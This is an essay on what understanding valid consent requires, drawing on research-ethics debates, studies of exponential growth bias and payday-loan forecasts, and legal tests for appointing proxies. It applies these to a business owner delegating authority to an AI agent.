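Dougherty's requirement also needs a limit. Without one, it would invalidate the consent of a patient who had a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew the dangers. The principle behind the requirement supplies this limit, because it applies only if the person receiving consent knows that the person giving it is badly placed to decide. Dougherty also leaves open how much a person must know about a major risk, which is a more practical weakness. He suggests working this out by considering cases in which communication is impossible, but people's intuitions about such cases may differ.

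### Should the standard depend on the risk?

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, says that the standard view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should try to make participants understand, but failing to do so does not necessarily make the consent invalid. His argument, first published in 2003, concerns trials that are past the earliest phase of testing, have passed an independent ethics review, and have risks worth taking for the participant's medical benefit alone. He holds that consent to such a trial can be valid even if the participant misunderstands its risks and benefits, because the purpose of understanding is to protect her interests, and the review has already protected them.

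Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that almost no trials qualify. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that don't benefit the participant, so joining is slightly worse for her than ordinary care. This conclusion depends on what joining is compared with, and Jansen (2022) notes in *Two Models of Informed Consent* that the right comparison is sometimes with no treatment at all. Many more trials would count as beneficial for a patient who can't get ordinary care.

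Bromwich's other objection is harder to answer. Sreenivasan suggests accepting a person's agreement to a beneficial trial even if she doesn't understand it, just as everyone accepts a refusal made without understanding. But if a patient agrees to an injection without knowing what it is, someone puts a needle into her body without real permission, whereas nobody touches her if she refuses. Favourable odds don't remove that wrong. However, the objection applies only to people who don't know what the researchers will do to them, so it doesn't show that participants must understand the odds.

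Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, propose that consent is valid when the process is fair to both sides. They object that, under the standard view, researchers lack fair notice of when they may rely on someone's agreement. A post on the blog of PRIM&R, a US research-ethics organisation, describes their two main examples, both trials for depression. In the first, researchers compare two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits, and some participants wrongly believe that their doctor will choose which one they get. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn these people away. In the second, participants may receive a placebo. In their view, the same mistake invalidates consent here, because participants who make it do not realise they might go without effective treatment.

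The post objects that people should always understand that they are taking part in research, however low the risk. This is persuasive because people can care about more than their own safety. Someone might refuse even a harmless blood test if she knew it would help a study whose purpose she opposed. Jansen raises a different problem for views that require only a fair opportunity to be informed. Suppose a participant has had every chance to learn about a trial but doesn't want to, and the researcher knows it. If it would be wrong to enrol him, valid consent must require more than a fair opportunity.

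Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, think that Miller and Wertheimer have given up the standard view too quickly. They keep its requirement of understanding for every study and vary how hard researchers must check:

- For a simple study with three blood draws, the researcher can assume that a competent adult has understood a clear explanation.
- If the study includes a lumbar puncture for research purposes only, she might informally ask the participant why he is willing to join.
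- For an early trial of a new brain cancer treatment, someone independent of the study might give him a formal quiz.

They argue, partly on statistical grounds, that a person who volunteers for a dangerous study is more likely to have misunderstood it, because most people become less willing to join a study as its risks rise. In one interview study they cite, 63 of 263 participants said the research they had joined carried no risk at all. The proposal explains why dangerous trials need more testing of participants' understanding, without implying that the truth about randomisation matters in only one of the two depression trials. However, it does not specify how much understanding of a risk is enough, so whoever writes the quiz must still choose a pass mark.

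### A legal duty to secure comprehension

In *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, Koch (2024) proposes making patients' understanding a legal requirement for medical treatment in the United States. The law currently focuses on what doctors disclose. Koch argues that this encourages them to disclose too much to avoid liability, which can leave patients overwhelmed and less well informed. Under the proposed rule, doctors would have to make sure patients understood the risks, benefits and alternatives, for instance by asking them to repeat the information in their own words.

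A court could ask whether the patient understood, or whether the doctor made sure that the patient did. Koch prefers the first question because the second could easily become another question about disclosure. But a judge might then have to decide, years later, what a patient understood on the morning of an operation. The patient may honestly misremember, especially if the operation went badly. The doctor could also be liable for a misunderstanding she could not have noticed. Koch acknowledges that comprehension can be hard to measure reliably but thinks further research could help.

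The proposal's effect on inequality is uncertain. Koch cites a review in which 10 of the 19 studies that examined education linked lower education to lower comprehension scores, and hopes that the duty would bring less educated patients more help. This could happen if a low score led to a better explanation. But doctors who feared being sued might delay or withhold treatment from the patients who found it hardest to pass. A rule that required reasonable checks and further explanation would reduce this danger, although Koch likes this version less.

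### Experiences that nobody can foresee

People can't fully meet a requirement to understand the effects of what they consent to when one of those effects is an experience they have never had. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. In an earlier version, from Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), all your friends and relatives have already accepted and tell you it is wonderful, but you still can't know what it would be like for you.

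The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such an experience transformative. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it teaches a person something she could not have imagined beforehand, as tasting a durian does on a small scale. It also transforms her personally, for instance by changing what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the medical example of surgery that gives someone a new sense, such as hearing.

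Appreciation should not require knowing what the outcome will feel like. If it did, a woman who has always been deaf could not validly consent to surgery that might let her hear, and neither could anyone else in her position, which would be absurd. Ezra's case supports the same conclusion, since he could agree to sex without knowing how it would feel.

She can still appreciate the risks of the operation, whether surgeons could reverse it, how long the training afterwards will take, and how her work and friendships might change. She can also recognise that she can't predict how she will feel about hearing, and that her priorities may shift. A tester could ask about all of this. If the tester asked what hearing will be like, a confident description would be a worse sign than "I can't know that yet".

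Koch cites Edward Jacobs, who argues that one purpose of understanding is to help people decide in line with their values. A treatment such as psychotherapy with psychedelic drugs may make this harder if patients can't weigh an experience they can't imagine. If so, no explanation will fully remove the difficulty.

Paul's vampire story also weakens a natural way to check a consent test, which is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they agreed. Every vampire in the story is glad, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they value, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that they chose well by their earlier standards.

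### Valid consent and good decisions

Some of this disagreement arises because consent procedures have more than one purpose. Millum and Bromwich distinguish obtaining valid consent from helping people make good decisions. They imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation and barely skims the form. He may know enough to permit the surgery, yet it seems wrong to enrol him. Millum and Bromwich explain this by a duty of care, which becomes more demanding the more the participant has to lose.

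This distinction has practical consequences, although critics may find it too convenient, since any case in which ignorance seems to matter could be attributed to the duty of care. Someone who gives away a lawn blower because she misheard the request as one for her mower has reason to ask for it back, but she has no such reason if she understood the request and merely made a poor decision.

The two purposes also call for different tests. A test of validity should assess each essential fact separately, because knowing other facts doesn't make up for not knowing what one has authorised. An average score like the QuIC's is therefore unsuitable. If the person gets an essential fact wrong, the researcher should explain it again and not go ahead until the person understands it. A test of quality can use a graded score. A low score calls for more explanation or more time, but a competent adult may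 still decide to proceed.

On the minimal account, a question about side effects tests the quality of the decision, but on the standard view, if the side effects are serious enough, it tests whether the consent is valid.

### What the owner of the wholesale firm must understand

An owner who delegates to an AI agent also needs to know what she is authorising. Suppose the terms let the agent pass tasks to other programs (lawyers call this sub-delegation). If we treat the company that supplies the agent as the other party, her possible mistakes would affect the validity of her consent under the two main views as follows.

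| What the owner fails to grasp | Minimal account | Standard view |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may renew contracts as well as reorder stock | No valid consent to renewals | No valid consent to renewals |
| The agent may pass tasks to other programs | No valid consent to sub-delegation | No valid consent to sub-delegation |
| She may withdraw the agent's authority, and how | Consent in doubt | Consent in doubt |
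| Withdrawing will be slow and costly once the employee has left | Valid, if the supplier hid nothing | Invalid if the effect is foreseeable and material |
| Fewer errors will come to light after the employee leaves | Valid, if the supplier hid nothing | Invalid if the effect is foreseeable and material |

On Dougherty's view, she would also need to know the major risks and the alternatives, such as keeping the employee longer. Whether slower withdrawal counts as a major risk would depend on how badly a mistake by the agent could damage the firm.

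The spending limit is harder to classify because it is part of what she authorises, but it also grows in a way she may not foresee. An owner who overlooks the compounding will expect a limit of 5,600 euros after a year, when it will actually be 10,700. Vincent's needle suggests how the minimal account applies here. If she meant to allow whatever the formula produces, she has authorised the full amount, even if it surprises her. If she meant a rise of 300 euros a month, she and the supplier share an understanding only up to 5,600 euros, though a court might well hold her to the written terms anyway.

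On the minimal account, a supplier could test whether a customer's consent is valid by asking her what the agent may do, how much it may spend after a year, whether it may bring in other programs, and how she can stop it. To test the quality of her decision, the supplier would have to ask what she would do if she wanted to stop the agent in the ninth month, and who would then do the work.

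## Testing whether people can work out consequences, including compounding ones

When a supplier asks the owner of the wholesale firm what she would do to stop the agent in the ninth month, she has to work out the answer because it isn't in the terms. Some philosophers think that the ability to work out such answers separates understanding something from merely knowing it, and their examples help show how to write a question that tests this ability.

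### From fact questions to what-if questions

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a young boy whose house burns down and who learns from the fire chief that faulty wiring caused it. The boy seems to know the cause, since his source is reliable, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses this example alongside one from Alison Hills. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from a trustworthy authority. If a friend then asks her about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she may have nothing to say. Hills concludes that she knows the reason but doesn't understand it.

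Grimm himself thinks that people grasp a cause when they see how changing it would change the effect. Someone who sees this can answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions. Grimm thinks the boy has some understanding, though less than the fire chief, if he sees that the house would not have burned down with sound wiring. Similarly, most cooks know that onions make their eyes water, but a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also predict which other vegetables would do it.

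If understanding comes in degrees, no single what-if question can separate people who understand from people who don't. Very easy ones may test little more than a fact question does. Grimm suspects that nobody can really believe that faulty wiring caused a fire without seeing that sound wiring would have prevented it, and that a boy who missed this would only be repeating what the fire chief told him. A tester therefore has to decide how far her questions should go beyond the disclosed facts.

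A tester can turn a fact question into a what-if question by changing one condition and asking what follows. "By how much does the agent's spending limit rise each month?" is a fact question, and the answer is 15%. A what-if version is "Suppose someone reports one error during the first year. How much lower will the limit be at the end of the year than it would have been with no errors reported?" The answer is about 1,400 euros, because the limit misses one rise and reaches 9,300 euros instead of 10,700. An owner who thinks the limit rises by 300 euros every month will answer 300.

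The tester could also ask what would happen to the limit if the owner stopped reading the agent's contracts while the agent kept making the same number of mistakes. The limit would probably rise more often, because only reported errors hold it back.

These questions resemble the vignettes in the South African vaccine research, but here the terms largely determine the answer, so the owner's moral views are less likely to affect it. As with quizzes, an owner can still rehearse the answers if the supplier reuses the questions. The tester also has to say which conditions stay the same. Otherwise, an owner might reply that the limit would fall because she would notice the problem and renegotiate, which changes a condition the tester meant to hold fixed.

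### Comparing predictions with what happened

Many consequences depend on more than the terms people agree to, so a tester can't calculate the right answer in advance. She can ask people to predict what will happen, then wait to see whether they were right.

Economists have tested this with payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical fee is 15 dollars for every 100 dollars borrowed for two weeks. Many people take out another loan soon after repaying the last one, and a person who borrows 100 dollars five times in a row pays 75 dollars in fees. The lender discloses the fee, but the total cost depends on how often the person borrows again.

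Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested whether borrowers foresee this. In early 2019, they surveyed customers at 41 stores of a large lender in Indiana. Borrowers estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks, choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Indiana requires lenders to report every payday loan to a state database, so the researchers could check whether each person borrowed again without relying on borrowers' memory or honesty.

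The 1,205 borrowers with usable answers predicted, on average, a 70% chance of borrowing again. In the control group, 74% did. The researchers had described the study to 103 academics, regulators and other specialists, who expected borrowers' predictions to be 30 percentage points too low.

Borrowers who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, gave predictions that were 20 points too low. The rest were right on average. The more experienced borrowers may have learned from earlier loans, but the researchers could not assign experience at random, so people who borrow often may already have been different. Allcott and colleagues think learning is more likely, partly because in their model people who foresee their own behaviour well would borrow again less often. They also cite an experiment by Bertrand and Morse, in which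 first-time borrowers who learned about the fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing went on to borrow less.

The researchers also asked all the borrowers to predict what they would do if they could earn 100 dollars by staying out of payday debt for eight weeks, then made this offer to some of them at random. Borrowers predicted that the offer would lower their chance of borrowing to 50%, but 70% of those who received it borrowed. Experienced borrowers were no more accurate than inexperienced ones at predicting their borrowing with the offer. Since experienced borrowers had predicted well without the offer, they were worse than inexperienced ones at judging how much difference it would make.

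On Grimm's account, this looks like a gap in understanding, because experienced borrowers could predict the usual case but not a changed one. Allcott and colleagues are more cautious and think the error may come from the unusual offer, which people could easily forget. Recipients claimed only 44% of the 100-dollar gift cards, compared with 76% of the 10-dollar cards they received for taking the survey. Some borrowers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If forgetting was the main cause, borrowers misjudged their memory rather than their finances, though they were still wrong about what they would do.

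### Scoring a single prediction

A group's average prediction can be accurate even if its members' predictions are not. Suppose that 74 of 100 borrowers will borrow again. If 74 say they certainly will and 26 say they certainly won't, the average prediction is exactly right. But all 26 who say they won't may borrow again, and 26 of those who say they will may not. In that case, 52 of the 100 are wrong about themselves.

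The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, detects such errors because it compares each prediction with its own outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. When there are several forecasts, the researcher averages their scores. The 100 borrowers in the example would average 0.52, so they would have done better by all saying 50%.

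Squaring the error gives people a reason to report what they believe. If the real chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is zero only when the forecast equals the real chance, so on average nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. The term p(1 − p) comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. For an event with a 74% chance, this term is about 0.19. A forecast that is 20 points too low adds only 0.04 to that.

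One outcome is weak evidence of how well a person forecasts. Imagine two borrowers who each have a 70% chance of borrowing again. One forecasts 70% and the other forecasts 50%. The borrower who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever she does. The one who says 70% scores 0.09 if she borrows and 0.49 if she does not. The worse forecaster therefore has a 30% chance of getting the better (lower) score.

A single outcome can still refute a claim of certainty. If the owner says there is no chance that the agent will renew a contract on bad terms this year, one bad renewal proves her wrong. If she says the chance is 10%, a bad renewal is a reason to ask how she arrived at that figure, but it doesn't show that the figure was wrong. Only a series of predictions could show whether she tends to be too confident, but she may delegate something this important just once.

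A good score doesn't prove understanding either. A borrower might say 70% because she read that figure in a leaflet, or because she knows that her rent is due before her next two paydays. She would get the same score either way, but only the second reason would help her predict what would happen if her rent went up.

Predicting one's own behaviour can also change it. Allcott and colleagues did not pay borrowers for accurate predictions, because someone who wanted to borrow less could have predicted a low chance of borrowing again and used the payment as a motive to make that come true. An owner who predicts that she will check every contract may likewise check more of them because she said she would. That would be good for the firm, but it would make her prediction a poorer test of her foresight.

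Outcomes also arrive too late to protect the person who made the prediction, so they are more useful for writing later tests. If a supplier knows how often earlier customers found that the agent had renewed a contract on bad terms, it can compare a new customer's expectations with that record before she signs.

### Underestimating growth that builds on itself

The future spending limit is easier to test because it can be calculated from the terms, but people often get such questions badly wrong. They tend to underestimate compounding growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

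William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Graphs did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that most people who saw numbers responded as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size, compared with about a twenty-fifth for graphs.

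The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman later looked for the same bias in household finances. They used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which respondents estimated the interest rate on a debt from a year of monthly repayments. About 98% gave a rate that was too low. For example, someone who borrows 1,000 dollars and repays 100 dollars a month for a year pays 200 dollars in interest, which looks like 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full 1,000 dollars only in the first month.

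People who made larger errors tended to have lower savings and more short-term debt. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that the survey question is an imperfect measure of the bias, because it takes several steps of arithmetic and the answer may depend on what rates people consider normal.

Levy and Tasoff therefore designed a more direct test and gave it to 569 American adults. In one question, asset A starts at 100 dollars and grows by 10% each period, while asset B does not grow. Participants had to say how much asset B must be worth to equal asset A after 20 periods. The answer is about 673 dollars, but someone who adds 10 dollars per period will say 300. Participants earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. They had a week to finish and could use calculators, spreadsheets or help from friends.

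The researchers summarised each person's answers to ten such questions in one number, α (alpha). When the growth rate i is the same in each of T periods, their formula for perceived growth is:

perceived growth = (1 + αi)ᵀ + T(1 − α)i

If α is 1, the formula becomes (1 + i)ᵀ, which is correct. If α is 0, it becomes 1 + Ti, which is linear growth. If α is between 0 and 1, it is as if only part of each period's growth compounded.

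The median α was 0.53. A third of the participants had an α of almost exactly 0, which means straight-line growth, and only 4% were almost exactly right. People probably don't match straight-line growth so precisely by gut feeling, so many of them must have done a calculation, perhaps with a calculator, and used the wrong rule.

Education and age did not predict α, but savings did, even after Levy and Tasoff controlled for income, education and other differences. An α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55% to 90% more accumulated assets. The test may therefore measure something that affects real decisions, although people with savings may also have learned about compound interest by watching their money grow.

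### What the owner's answer would show

Suppose a tester asks the owner what the agent's spending limit will be after 24 months and she says 20,000 euros. That is ten times the starting limit of 2,000 euros, so her α is the value that solves:

(1 + 0.15α)²⁴ + 24 × 0.15 × (1 − α) = 10

The solution is about 0.63. This puts her somewhat above the median in Levy and Tasoff's study, but her answer is only about a third of the correct one. The error also grows with time:

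| α | Expected limit after 12 months | Expected limit after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 5,600 euros | 9,200 euros |
| 0.53 (the median) | 6,700 euros | 15,900 euros |
| 0.63 (the owner) | 7,200 euros | 20,000 euros |
| 1 (correct) | 10,700 euros | 57,000 euros |

She would look much better informed if asked about the first year than if asked about the second year. The tester should therefore ask about the longest period the owner might leave the arrangement alone.

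The owner may also have a good reason for saying 20,000 euros. If she expects reported errors to keep the limit from rising in seven or eight of the 24 months, her answer is about right, and she has understood both the compounding and the condition. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by telling her to assume that nobody reports an error, or by asking how she got her answer.

A single answer also gives an unreliable estimate of α, which Levy and Tasoff found hard to measure precisely even with ten questions. A person's α may also vary between questions. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), Swiss university students estimated without a calculator how many people would have a disease after 30 days, starting from 974 cases. At 9% growth a day, the median answer was 5,000 and the correct one about 13,000. At 26% a day, the median was 15,000 and the correct answer about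 a million. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, these medians correspond to an α of about 0.5 at 9% growth and 0.3 at 26%. A test for the owner should therefore use the growth rate in her own contract.

### When the growth rate changes

Schonger and Sele also asked participants how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 986,000, and the median answer was 8,600.

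Students could have answered by subtracting their estimate for slow growth from their estimate for fast growth, but only 23% gave exactly that figure. Three-quarters of the others gave a smaller one, so they underestimated the benefit of slower growth even more than their own growth estimates implied.

The order of the questions seemed to matter. Students who had already estimated the fast and slow growth gave answers closer to the difference between their two estimates. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the analysis left out students whose estimate of avoided infections was higher than their estimate for fast growth. But if the effect is real, a tester who first takes the owner through the separate sums may be teaching her how to answer the what-if question. That helps her before she signs, but it makes her answer weaker evidence of what she would have worked out alone.

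For the firm, a comparable question is how much lower the limit would be after 24 months if it rose by 10% a month instead of 15%. At 10%, it would be about 19,700 euros, more than 37,000 euros lower than at 15%. An owner who ignores compounding would expect a difference of only 2,400 euros and might not bother to negotiate.

### Ways to improve the answers

Different wording can help a good deal. Schonger and Sele gave some students the time it took for cases to double instead of the growth rate. For the faster growth, the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000, still far below a million. At 15% a month, the agent's spending limit doubles about every five months. An owner who hears this can count almost five doublings in two years and see that the limit will be below 64,000 euros.

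However, a tester who mentions the doubling time has done part of the calculation for her. If the contract gives only the monthly percentage, a good answer to the easier question doesn't show that she understood the contract. It would be better to put the doubling time in the contract too.

Warning people about the bias seems to be less effective. Between 83% and 91% of the Swiss students, depending on the wording they saw, thought that most other participants had underestimated the growth, yet most of them underestimated the faster growth themselves. In a separate experiment, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers. A calculator can correct arithmetic errors but not a mistaken idea of how the growth works. Levy and Tasoff also gave some participants a graph of how 100 dollars would grow, and it made no difference.

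Training can improve people's answers, but the improvement may not last. In *How to Decrease the Amortization Bias*, people did better on debt problems straight after a tutorial. About three weeks later, most of those taught a rule of thumb could no longer apply it, while those who had learned through experience kept more of their improvement. A test straight after a supplier's tutorial could therefore make the owner look better prepared than she will be when she next decides whether to keep the arrangement.

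### Confusing a total with what flows into it

People also make mistakes about quantities that accumulate without compounding. Researchers call the accumulated quantity a stock, and whatever adds to it or takes from it a flow. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water running in from the tap and out through the drain are flows. The water level rises whenever more comes in than goes out, even if someone is slowly closing the tap.

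Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of a half-hour. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They answered four questions:

| Question | Share who answered correctly |
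|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 31% |

The two questions about the number of people in the store require no calculation. The number rises as long as more people are entering than leaving, so it peaks at minute 13, where the two lines on the graph cross. After that, it falls by more than it had risen, so the store is emptiest at the end.

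The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the number of people inside was changing fastest. 29% of the students said the store was fullest at minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people assume a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. In their further experiments, familiar settings, simpler tasks, different displays and greater motivation did not remove the problem. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same error in another experiment, with 400 participants.

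The wholesale firm has a similar problem with contracts that nobody has reviewed. Suppose the agent renews 12 contracts in the first month and one fewer in each month after that, while the owner reviews six a month:

| Month | Renewed | Reviewed | Still unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
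| 7 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

The owner's backlog grows for six months and only begins to fall in the eighth, but she may think it is shrinking because the number of renewals falls every month. A tester could show her the first two columns of figures and ask when the backlog will be largest.

Over 24 months without a reported error, the monthly spending limits add up to about 368,000 euros, the most the agent could spend in that time. An owner who correctly calculates the final limit as 57,000 euros may still never have thought about that total.

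### Effects without a known growth rate

Some effects of delegation can't be calculated with a formula. An owner who lets an agent negotiate with suppliers may gradually get worse at negotiating. She may then leave more of it to the agent, which gives her even less practice. Her loss of skill can compound in this way, but no contract specifies the rate.

It is doubtful that someone who does well on compounding sums would also foresee losing a skill. Many of the Swiss students did not apply their own growth estimates to a closely related question about slower growth. The graduate students had studied calculus, which covers this kind of accumulation, and most still misjudged how full a store was. Experienced payday borrowers predicted their usual behaviour well but misjudged how they would respond to an unfamiliar offer, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that such learning is specific to its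 context. None of these researchers tested predictions about lost skill, so this evidence is only indirect.

Savings accounts grow by compound interest, which is what Levy and Tasoff's questions are about. The link between α and savings is therefore no evidence of a more general ability that would make people with a high α better at foreseeing what will happen to their own skills.

Someone who is good at growth calculations could still go wrong by applying them too widely. Schonger and Sele warn against treating all growth as either straight-line or exponential, and note that many processes that begin exponentially later reach a limit. The owner's negotiating skill might decline quickly at first and then level off, or it might hardly change for a year and then prove inadequate when she has to deal with a new supplier. If she confidently said she would lose 5% of it every month, the tester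 should ask where that figure came from.

It would be better to ask how the effects are connected. The tester could ask what will happen to the owner's knowledge of prices if she stops negotiating, how that will affect her ability to spot a bad renewal, and what she would do differently if she noticed it happening. In a good answer, she would say that each change makes the next more likely, and she might add that she doesn't know how fast the changes would happen.

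To check whether the owner is right about the speed, the tester would need to compare her prediction with an outcome. Before the agent starts, the owner could price ten sample contracts without help and predict how many she will price well after six months of leaving the work to it. When the six months are up, she could price ten similar ones. The result would be a rough guide, since a score out of ten depends partly on luck and she might practise because she knew a test was coming. But if she predicted nine and managed four, she would have good reason to reconsider how much of the negotiating to leave to the agent.

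## Handing over authority that is hard to take back

An owner who has lost her negotiating skills can't easily take the work back from the agent. This kind of problem rarely arises in medical consent tests because they mostly concern procedures that a doctor can describe beforehand, such as a biopsy. Someone who appoints a proxy to decide on their behalf, however, permits decisions that nobody has yet had to make.

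Doctors and courts already assess whether people can hand over this kind of authority, often because someone with dementia or a learning disability wants to choose who will decide for them.

### An interview about appointing a proxy

In 2006, Scott Kim and Paul Appelbaum proposed criteria for the capacity to appoint a proxy for research decisions, which Appel (2022) summarises in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*. After a full explanation, the person should understand the key facts about research and apply them to themselves. They should also be able to say whether they want a proxy, name one and explain the choice. *Decision-making capacity to execute a health care proxy* (2000) had already set out guidelines for testing the capacity to appoint a health care proxy, but a research proxy may have to accept risks that bring the patient no benefit.

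Kim and colleagues later designed an interview for this purpose, the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Assessment. Suppose an interviewer using the 2006 criteria asks a man with Alzheimer's disease whom he would appoint. He might say, "My daughter. She'd decide about studies when I can't follow them, and she knows I hate needles." He would then have explained what a proxy does and why he chose her. If he says only that his daughter is a lovely girl, he hasn't yet shown that he knows what she would do for him.

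Kim and colleagues used their interview in the 2011 study in which five psychiatrists often disagreed about who could consent to a drug trial. They asked 188 people with Alzheimer's disease not only about that trial but also about appointing a proxy and joining a riskier trial of brain surgery, and the psychiatrists judged capacity for each decision. The Hospitalist's *Have the conversation early* gives the counts:

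| Trial | People judged unable to consent | Of these, able to appoint a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | 106 | 40 (38%) |
| Brain surgery trial | 157 | 86 (55%) |

The second percentage is higher because the surgery group includes 51 more people, most of whom could presumably consent to the drug trial and were therefore less impaired. If everyone who failed on the drug trial also failed on the surgery trial, 46 of those 51 people, or about nine in ten, could appoint a proxy. Most of the people who could not consent even to the drug trial could not appoint a proxy either.

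Kim concludes that people can usually still make a valid proxy appointment after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. That depends on when the diagnosis comes. Kim also told The Hospitalist that people with poor access to health care tend to seek help later, when they may no longer be able to appoint anyone.

Unreliable verdicts could have inflated the 38%. The psychiatrists may have agreed more often about appointing a proxy than about the drug trial, since the questions about a proxy are simpler. But a patient near the borderline for both decisions could still, by luck, be judged unable to consent to the trial but able to appoint a proxy. Counting the patients with the opposite result, able to consent but unable to appoint, would help check this. If there were many, luck would explain a good deal of the 38%. A clinic that relies on one assessor should also expect less consistent verdicts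 than a panel of five would give.

### Why appointing someone can take less understanding

The study's main finding makes sense if choosing a person draws on different abilities from choosing a treatment, as Navin, Wasserman and colleagues argue in *Who should get to choose their surrogates?* (2021). A patient choosing between treatments has to appreciate her condition and compare what each option would do for her, but when she chooses a surrogate she relies mainly on her relationships and on whom she trusts. In their view, she needs only a consistent preference for someone and an understanding that this person will make decisions for her.

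One objection is that people trust the wrong person. A patient may choose the son who visits every day without knowing that he would refuse the pain relief she wants. Navin and colleagues point out that most people choose their surrogates out of love and trust. This is a good reason not to hold impaired patients to a standard that healthy people don't meet, but it doesn't show that either group chooses well.

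The case for a low standard is also stronger when the patient can't make the decision herself. If her choice of proxy isn't recognised, relatives or a court will decide for her. The owner of the wholesale firm, by contrast, can keep making the decisions herself if she doesn't delegate them.

Appel reports that the case for a low standard for appointing a proxy is especially strong if the patient can revoke the appointment at any time and the proxy loses authority whenever the patient disagrees. By the same reasoning, an appointment that is hard to revoke should require more understanding.

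### What an English donor must understand

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, authorises another, the attorney, to act for them. An ordinary power ends if the donor loses mental capacity, but an enduring power continues. In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), an English court decided whether an enduring power was valid if the donor understood what it was but already could not manage her own affairs.

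Mr Justice Hoffmann held that it could be. He saw no logical reason why someone who could not exercise her powers should be unable to give them to somebody else. But it would not be enough for a donor to realise only that "Cousin William" would be looking after his property. The donor should understand four things, the first two only if the power is that wide:

- The attorney will be able to take complete authority over the donor's affairs.
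- The attorney will generally be able to do anything with the donor's property that the donor could have done.
- The authority will continue if the donor is or becomes mentally incapable.
- If that happens, the donor will not be able to revoke the power unless a court confirms it.

This standard is more demanding than the one Navin and colleagues propose, because the donor has to know how far the authority extends, how long it lasts and when it becomes hard to take back. But the donor doesn't have to be able to judge investments or predict what the attorney will do with them.

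Hoffmann thought the law protected donors well enough that the standard did not need to be very high. *In the Matter of JG* (Humphreys, 2026), a judgment from Northern Ireland, shows how much depends on that protection. JG, a 30-year-old man with cerebral palsy and a learning disability, had received about £3.2 million in damages for medical negligence, which the court managed for him. Delays in getting access to the money left his swimming pool out of use for two years. He wanted to appoint his mother and a law firm's trust company as his attorneys.

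In April 2024, a doctor found that JG lacked the capacity to do this but was gaining experience of managing money. In October, the same doctor found that JG understood all four matters. A court official, the Master, still refused to register the power, partly because the money would leave the court's close supervision. After a second expert also found that JG understood the four matters, the judge, Humphreys, allowed JG's appeal. He held that registration did not depend on whether the arrangement was in JG's best interests, though he thought it had clear advantages.

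He answered the Master's worry about supervision by pointing to the remaining safeguards. The attorneys owe JG fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty), and the court can still give them directions, demand their accounts and make them repay excessive fees. These safeguards are a persuasive reason not to require JG to understand investment management, but that reason would not apply to an arrangement without them.

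People in England and Wales now make lasting powers of attorney instead of enduring powers, and they must understand more to do so. According to WTLR's *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022), a donor must also understand who the attorneys are, when they can act, that the donor can revoke the power while he has capacity, and the pros and cons of making it. The judge added that courts should not require too much understanding, and that a donor need not understand every possible consequence.

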